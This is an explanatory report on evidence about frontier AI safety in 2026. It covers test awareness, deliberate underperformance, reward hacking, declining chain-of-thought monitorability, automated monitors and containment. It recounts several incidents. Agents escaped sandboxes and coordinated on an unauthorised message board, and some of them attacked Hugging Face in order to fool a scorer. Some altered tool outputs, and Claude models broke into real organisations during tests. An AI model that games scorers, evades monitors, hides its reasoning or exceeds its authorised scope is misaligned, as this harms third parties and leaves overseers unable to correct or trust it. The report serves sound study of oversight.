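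In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae reported. This is the opposite of the obvious fear, that models will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Their outputs mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

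Hsu and Arnesen think that the models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the difference. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its data, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for an attack. When the researchers then varied the prompt, telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially.

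This conflicts less with the Fable 5.2 result than it seems to, because the line that reduced Fable's cheating also contained a hint about what the benchmark measured. The study covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, it suggests that developers cannot assume which way a model's recognition of a test will distort the result.

A model that recognizes a test of ability could also deliberately score badly to seem less dangerous. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's also fell. The experiment shows that the models can underperform on request, not that they do so unprompted. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety-related tasks, according to the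 AI publication Transformer. The UK AI Security Institute looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research and found none, though a model might have recognized that test too.

### What outside testers could learn about Astra

Apollo had three days to test Astra, and only two of them included high-volume access with a readable chain of thought. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a far lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. Apollo could detect the remaining cases only because it ran the task so many times. A tester who ran it 50 times would probably have seen none.

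Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found low rates of misbehaviour. It concluded that these rates were not "substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned or misaligned, because the testing period was short and the rate of evaluation awareness was high. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez made the stronger claim that the testers had told OpenAI they "couldn't tell whether Astra was safe" and that OpenAI had released it anyway. Apollo's conclusion covered only its own tests, and Apollo did not say that nobody could judge the model's safety by other means.

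The UK AI Security Institute got a clearer and more worrying result. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the exercise is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a test may be more dangerous, however, and the institute added that other companies' models had described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their scope. The institute also did not have time to complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra when it worked as an agent.

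Such shortages are common. A time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models because its capacity is limited. Its public tracker lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without figures.

More time would not give evaluators the access they lack. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of an older model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR wrote that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI has since agreed to a four-month pilot in which six Apollo specialists will see some of its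 code, training data and unfinished models, although the company can still restrict what they see.

### What fifty clean tests are worth

An invented example illustrates how much it matters whether a model can recognise a test. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. If it is unsafe, it misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the tests it does. If it is safe, it never misbehaves. The evaluators run 50 independent tests and see no misbehaviour.

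Let *p* be the initial chance that the model is unsafe, *q* the chance that an unsafe model misbehaves in a test it does not recognise, *r* the share of tests it recognises, and *n* the number of tests. An unsafe model misbehaves in any one test with probability *q*(1 − *r*), so the probability that it passes all of them is

*L* = [1 − *q*(1 − *r*)]^*n*

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

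*P*(unsafe after *n* clean tests) = *pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that an unsafe model passes all 50 | Chance that the model is unsafe after 50 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Half | 28.2% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 88.2% | 8.9% |

If the model recognises 95% of the tests, the evaluators learn almost nothing, since their estimate only falls from 10% to about 9%. If it recognises half, and each recognition is independent of the others, the effect is about the same as discarding half the tests, and the evaluators can make up for it by running 100 tests.

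But a model that spots one test because the simulated tools give odd replies will probably spot every other test that uses those tools, so recognition is unlikely to be independent across tests. In the extreme case, an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising all the tests and a 50% chance of recognising none. It still recognises half of them on average, but the chance that the model is unsafe after 50 clean tests is now 5.6%. More tests of the same kind can never bring this below about 5.3%, because a model that recognises every test will pass them all.

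The assumed 5% rate of misbehaviour also favours the evaluators, because rarer misbehaviour is harder to detect. If an unsafe model misbehaved as rarely as Astra falsified labels, 50 clean tests would leave the estimate at about 9.3%, even if the model never recognised a test. On the other hand, the example assumes that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and the models Hsu and Arnesen studied often did not.

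### Getting better evidence

The most direct way to address this problem is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the final step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's. Among tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

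This is probably OpenAI's best answer to the suspicion that Astra behaved well only because it was being tested. The simulation was also fairly convincing. When OpenAI had another model try to tell the simulated endings from the originals, it mistook Astra's ending for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But OpenAI's own programmers are not typical users, and the monitor relied on the chain of thought, which reveals less in Astra than in its predecessor.

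Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, doubts that results like these mean the cause of the misbehaviour has been fixed. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked planted targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Transformer reported that Greenblatt thought such a sudden drop suggested "papering over specific problems". OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This makes it less likely that Astra memorised the right response, but the model could still have learned to avoid anything that looks like a trap.

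Monitoring after release avoids some of these doubts because it observes the model doing real work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors all of Astra's tool use by customers for signs of misalignment. But Hsu and Arnesen's models sometimes mistook even real use for a test. OpenAI also warns that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or step in only after the harm has occurred.

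In December OpenAI described using fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures. Infobae reported that the audits had caught models fabricating records without telling the user, among other things. Several kinds of evidence are more convincing together if each would fail for a different reason. Suppose the evaluators in the example have put the chance that the model is unsafe at 3%, and they add an audit that an unsafe model would pass one time in three. If the audit is independent of the earlier tests, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If the model passes by recognising the audit, as it recognised the tests, the chance may hardly fall.

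METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour. METR might worry more about future models that showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to hide them. It argues that ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

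## Training and monitoring: setting a model's aims and seeing what it does

Tests alone cannot establish that a model is safe, so developers also rely on training it to pursue the right aims and on noticing when it does something wrong. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers both unreliable. He described modern AI as "grown more than designed" (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*). Researchers can study parts of a model's behaviour but do not yet understand it as a whole.

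Pachocki divides alignment into goal alignment, or whether a model follows the task it has been given, and value alignment, or whether it applies broader human principles in unfamiliar or hostile situations. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive by deleting old files. Goal alignment is enough for the agent to delete those files and leave the rest alone. Value alignment matters if one old folder holds the only copy of a colleague's work and the instructions did not mention it.

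Developers can reward behaviour that matches a written specification, or that a second model predicts people would approve of. They can also try to build on patterns of good behaviour the model learned in pre-training. Mitchell reports that Pachocki thinks either method can fail in new settings, or when further training pushes the model towards difficult objectives.

### Why penalising cheating may not remove it

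Suppose a developer is training a model to write a function that calculates shipping costs. The grader runs the function on 20 sample orders and gives one point if every answer is right. Honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, so they average 0.4 points. But sometimes the model writes a function that recognises only the 20 sample orders and returns the expected answers. This function gets the full point every time, even though it doesn't work on any other order. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so the model cheats more often as training continues.

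The developer notices this and adds a detector. Whenever it finds cheating, the model loses a point instead of gaining one. The detector catches the crude trick 90% of the time, so the trick now earns −0.8 points on average and soon disappears. But suppose the model occasionally produces a less obvious shortcut that the detector catches only 10% of the time. That shortcut earns 0.8 points on average, twice as much as honest work, so training reinforces it. The developer sees detected cheats fall sharply, just as they would if the model had become honest.

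More generally, if honest attempts succeed with probability *h* and the detector catches a given kind of cheating with probability *d*, cheating earns 1 − 2*d* points on average. It earns more than honest work whenever *d* is below (1 − *h*)/2. That threshold is 30% when honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, and 5% when they succeed 90% of the time. A more capable model therefore has less incentive to cheat on a given task, but developers tend to move on to harder tasks, where honest attempts fail more often. Developers can also increase the penalty, but a larger penalty does more damage whenever the detector mistakes honest work for cheating.

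Even a perfect detector of cheating would leave some doubt about what the model had learned. One model might have learned to solve the problem properly, and another to do whatever scores highest. If every cheat loses points, the two behave identically in training and may differ only when nobody is scoring them or when a new task rewards something harmful. Business Standard gives the example of a model that learns to bypass safety restrictions because doing so helps it score higher.

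Developers can look for signs of this in the chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, notes that Baker and colleagues had earlier detected reward hacking this way during reinforcement learning. But when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

OpenAI therefore tries to leave the model's private reasoning unsupervised during training. This may rule out process supervision, in which developers grade the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says process supervision might make models safer but may require training on the chain of thought. It adds that such training could turn out to be the right choice even if it makes models harder to monitor.

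### What developers have found in their own models

In August 2026, Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He did not say how serious the misalignment was. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a more specific Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set on what it may do.

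Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. An improvement in one version evidently may not carry over to the next. OpenAI may also have become stricter after the summer's incidents and rejected a model that it would once have released. Either way, its tests found a problem before the public release. GPT-6.2 Astra later cheated very little in Gray Swan's tests, although cheating is a different fault from exceeding authorised scope.

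A laboratory may also make heavy use of a model it never releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2", which the company was using, along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and data generation. An Anthropic spokesperson later told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

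Anthropic also rates the risk from misalignment in its system cards. It rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5, which it launched in September. The risk depends on how often a model misbehaves, how much damage it could do and how well its developer can monitor it, so a much more capable model could get a worse rating even if it behaved better. The ratings are words rather than probabilities, and Anthropic is grading its own product, but a company has little commercial reason to rate its new model as riskier than the old one.

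Some of Anthropic's other results are more encouraging. In a study it published in August 2026, AI agents that carry out research mitigated all ten target failures. This is good evidence that AI can speed up some alignment work, and it gives some support to Pachocki's view that progress on alignment comes with progress in AI. But somebody had already found these failures and could measure them. The study provides less evidence about faults that nobody has noticed, or about whether a fix will last when the next model goes through more training. The agents may also have an incentive to satisfy the measurement without fixing the fault, much like the model that memorised the shipping orders.

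### How much the checks can see

Developers therefore have to keep watching a model after training it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work.

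| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | How much activity it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Plans and reasons the model writes down | Anything the model works out without writing or leaves out | Every task with readable reasoning, if a program does the reading |
| Interpretability | Signals in the model's internal computations | Anything researchers do not know how to identify | Every task for simple detectors; a few cases for detailed studies |
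| Automated monitors | Suspicious actions, outputs and written reasoning | Harm that looks like ordinary work | All recorded activity, if the company pays for it |
| Human review | Mistakes and context that a program may misjudge | Cases nobody passes on, or work too complex to follow | A small share |

In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on how these checks might weaken, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. In Jordan Taylor's personal view, people at the time had "pretty decent oversight" and could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, sometimes because the systems admitted it. But he also thought researchers might be "playing on easy-mode", since more capable models would be better at subversion and would do work that people found harder to understand.

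By December he was less reassuring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in AISI's tests of frontier models before release, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is useful for monitoring partly because models need it. A model that cannot solve a problem in one go has to write down intermediate steps, much as a person uses scratch paper. If a harmful plan is complicated enough to need those steps, a monitor has a chance to read it. The text only has to contain enough to identify the harmful behaviour, even if it is an incomplete or inaccurate account of the model's internal computations.

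*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives good evidence that reading a model's chain of thought helps monitors. In practical settings, monitors that read it did better than monitors that saw only actions. Without the reasoning, which may reveal a plan beforehand, a monitor may have to wait until the agent does something suspicious. The paper also found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor.

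This advantage shrinks if the model needs to write down less of its reasoning. AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a mathematics problem is different from planning to sabotage a company. Still, a model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could probably hide more kinds of misbehaviour than its predecessors.

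凤凰网科技 also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

OpenAI's system card for Astra likewise reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when researchers pushed it to.

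Some of this decline appeared even when nobody had told Astra to avoid detection. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the system card covers both adversarial tests, where researchers encourage the model to evade monitoring, and tests where they do not. The adversarial results show what Astra could do if it tried to hide something, but not how often it tries. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals secret reasoning inside ordinary text, and suggested that the danger may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. AISI's mathematics results make this less reassuring, because models can apparently do more and more without writing out their reasoning.

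The decline seems to have several causes. Mitchell, citing Pachocki's essay, reports that models now talk to people and to other AI systems as they work, which makes the line between private reasoning and supervised communication less clear. If one agent leaves notes for another, for example, a developer who grades the notes could make them more useful but might also teach the agents to write what the grader wants to see.

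A change in how models are built could have a larger effect. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, passes information through a series of processing layers. A looped Transformer repeats some of those layers, which lets the model do more work before it writes the next word. Several safety experts were alarmed because they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

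Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. He told Pachocki, in a reply quoted by Fortune, that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. A company that gives up some efficiency to keep its models readable may lose customers to one that does not, and a shared standard could help with this.

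The November Axios report on unreleased models goes further than the published results. Its sources, more than two dozen unnamed people, said that the most advanced internal systems at Anthropic and OpenAI showed signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* quotes one researcher who predicted that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". With so many sources, the report is unlikely to reflect one disgruntled employee, but outsiders cannot tell how often the models behaved this way or whether researchers had told them to. According to Daily Sabah, some of the sources believed that the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted to halt training.

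### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on what a model writes. As a model processes text, it produces many internal values, called activations. Researchers can record these while the model gives true and false answers, then train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe may later detect a lie even when the model's written reasoning shows no sign of one. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used probes to study whether models recognise when they are being tested.

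A simple probe needs little computing power, so a company could run one on nearly everything a model does. But it is hard to know what the probe has detected. A probe trained to detect lies might detect medical topics instead if most of the false answers in its training examples were about medicine. Researchers also need to know which behaviour to look for and have reasonable examples of it. More detailed studies can trace how particular parts of a model contribute to an answer, but they take much more work and cover far fewer cases.

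Taylor wrote that when researchers build models with hidden goals, investigators can usually find those goals, for instance by examining the model's internals. He limited this claim to goals the model is aware of. A goal that arose by accident during training might be less distinct, and nobody would know it was there. These experiments are good evidence that investigators can detect some hidden goals, but failing to find one in a new model is weaker evidence that it has none.

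OpenAI says that Astra's results underline the importance of auditing techniques that do not depend on the chain of thought. Interpretability is an obvious candidate because it examines the model's internal computation, which continues even when the model writes less. But developers who rely on it because written reasoning has become less informative are replacing a method that anyone who reads English can partly check with one that needs specialists.

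### Automated monitors and human review

A laboratory's AI agents do too much for people to read it all, so companies use other AI models to review most of it. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning, alongside conventional security and network monitoring. A monitor can block an action before it causes harm or pass a suspicious case to a person.

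OpenAI monitors complete records of what Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their chains of thought. It also monitors customers' tool use in a similar way, at what it calls "significant compute cost". But even a monitor with access to the full record can misinterpret what an agent is doing.

AISI tested a monitor that saw only an agent's actions while the agent tried to leave a simulated restricted environment. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six. AISI used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful.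 However, it saw no sign that the decline in detection would reverse by itself. It also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

Wide coverage creates a lot of work for the people who review alerts. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and seriously misbehave in ten. The monitor catches 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flags one harmless task in every thousand. Reviewers then receive about 1,009 alerts a day, only nine of them for serious misbehavior. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 reviewers working eight-hour days. It could hire fewer by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then probably miss more of the serious cases.

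The reviewers would also struggle to notice if the monitor got worse. If it began to catch only half the serious cases, they would receive about 1,005 alerts instead of 1,009. To measure what a monitor misses, a company has to test it on cases where the right answer is known. OpenAI did this in work it published in October, using recorded and simulated incidents that included attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Such tests can reveal known weaknesses, but a future model may misbehave in ways unlike the recorded incidents.

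Human reviewers are most useful where the right decision depends on context. For example, a person may know that a colleague gave an agent permission to delete a database, or that the deletion makes no sense for the project. But reviewers need time and enough expertise to follow the work. According to Inc. Russia's account of a letter that AISI's leadership sent to the British prime minister in November, the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

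AISI warned in the letter that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. A mistake those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models, perhaps including the monitors. AISI acknowledged that it does not know when or how much AI development will accelerate, and much of its data comes from the companies. It still told the prime minister that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

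## Containment: AI agents that reached systems they were not meant to reach

A monitor is only useful if someone can stop an agent before it does serious damage. Containment limits what the agent can reach, which helps give people time to stop it.

Suppose a laboratory is training an agent to repair software. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, so that its mistakes affect nothing else. Engineers may also cut the sandbox off from the internet, which prevents the agent from looking up answers. If the agent gets out anyway, it should have no passwords or permissions for the laboratory's other systems. Its attempt to get out should also set off an alert, and whoever receives it should be able to shut the agent down at once.

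These layers back each other up only if they fail for different reasons. They also get in the way of work. Agents often need to download tools, for instance, so engineers leave some connections open, and a capable agent can probe each one.

### Why safeguards may be off inside a company

Developers usually test a model's hacking ability with some of the public version's safeguards turned off. A filter that blocks attacks would make the model look weaker than it is, so developers might underestimate what someone who bypassed the filter could do. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, it gave this reason for leaving its safeguards off.

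This is a good reason to turn off a filter but not a monitor, because a monitor can watch an agent without changing its score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring the chain of thought in many of its frontier training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. It did not run these monitors on the evaluations that led to the attack.

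Chan and Manning, of the think tank GovAI, say that such omissions are common. Chan told a briefing in September that models inside laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", Gioino reported. He thought that missing safeguards and too little red-teaming were potentially a factor in some of the year's incidents, but did not say which. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that safeguards were off in their cybersecurity tests. There is less evidence for the claim about everyday internal work, since both companies say they were already monitoring their staff's coding agents.

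### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible.

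Warning signs appeared during training. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by late May an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They fixed the faults they had found, and testing resumed. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

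The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. On 8 July one of them set up an unauthorised message board, where roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. The agents left their test environment by exploiting security flaws, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

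Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it.

A hypothetical example shows why the message board mattered so much. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. If they cannot communicate, about one agent gets out on average. If they can share what they find, one discovery allows all of them to get out, and the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%.

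Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal networks, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to investigate, and they connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the main attack began and about eight weeks after staff had seen the first signs. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

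### What the agents were trying to do

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that they broke in to steal test solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

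The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR found that they joined anyway because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Some agents refused on ethical grounds, and according to OpenAI a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

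Manning told reporters that the agents had been trying to "cover their tracks". METR did find deliberately altered tool outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, though all the alterations it saw were small tests. The agents were usually trying to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because people investigating an incident rely on the same transcripts.

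METR has much better evidence of what the agents did than of how the model came to behave this way. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they could not run the main model and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the origins of the behaviour and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

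### Other incidents in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

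| Date | Organisation running the agents | What the agents reached | Delay until disclosure | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Third-party systems | About eight months | Internet access left open by mistake; first search missed the case |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Live systems of three organisations | Up to about three months | Internet access left open by mistake; reliance on one layer of defence |
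| 25–28 July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Real people and organisations online | Seven days | No live monitoring designed for the test; internet policy out of date |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | An outside chatbot | About five days | A network restriction did not hold |

The details of the September incident come from a Press Trust of India report, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The incident happened during training, and OpenAI stopped the affected run. Reaching a chatbot is much less harmful than breaking into a company, but it is still a failure of containment.

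Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst direct damage in Anthropic's cases when it gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

The delays in detecting the incidents may be more worrying than the damage. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for searching, but it did not start until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have learned about the incidents much later.

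Other laboratories may have had similar incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which big developers' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. Because the count covers only reported cases, companies that look harder for incidents or disclose more of them will tend to appear worse.

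### How often agents exceed their limits

AISI has measured how often models take actions that are outside their task or explicitly forbidden. In its cybersecurity tests, every model attempted such actions at least sometimes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI's *Incident Report* on its own July incident lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, across a test of seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). The runs were not independent, so these percentages are not a reliable comparison of the two models. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents used accounts and other things that an earlier one had left behind. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

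In September, AISI published results from a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra, without being asked, attacked software that other systems depended on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

OpenAI found that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace settings. This finding and AISI's could both be right, although they seem to conflict. AISI tested the models on hacking, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off, and counted completed attacks. A more skilled model could complete more attacks even if it was no more inclined to attempt them. Instructions also make a big difference. The system card reported only 2 out-of-scope attacks in 500 runs under clearer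 limits.

### Misaligned agents or careless people

Anthropic first interpreted its incidents as closer to carelessness, arguing in July that the models falsely believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. The instructions did not specify where the models could look for the flag, and in one test the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Anthropic thinks proper isolation would have prevented all of the incidents.

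By September, Anthropic had revised its explanation of the models' behavior. It now found that they were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they would risk real harm to complete a task. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It had a commercial interest in its first explanation, so the change is some evidence that the new one is more accurate.

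The strongest evidence concerned Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding events. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This suggests that the evidence was clear enough and that the model's earlier reasoning had biased it.

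The configuration mattered more for Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model had stopped on its own when it realised its target was real, which Anthropic initially found encouraging, but when the researchers reran that case, the model usually continued.

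The Hugging Face attack is harder to blame on unrestricted access, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents and they broke through. Many of them wrote that they were exceeding their task, and a few refused to take part, which shows that the situation did not force the others to. However, when OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim describes the monitor OpenAI had in August, after studying the incident, so the one available in July might have done worse.

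AISI's incident contains evidence for both readings. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents had been told which simulated networks they could attack, but according to OpenAI nobody had told them explicitly how they could and could not use the internet. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve without going out of scope. But agents sometimes went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

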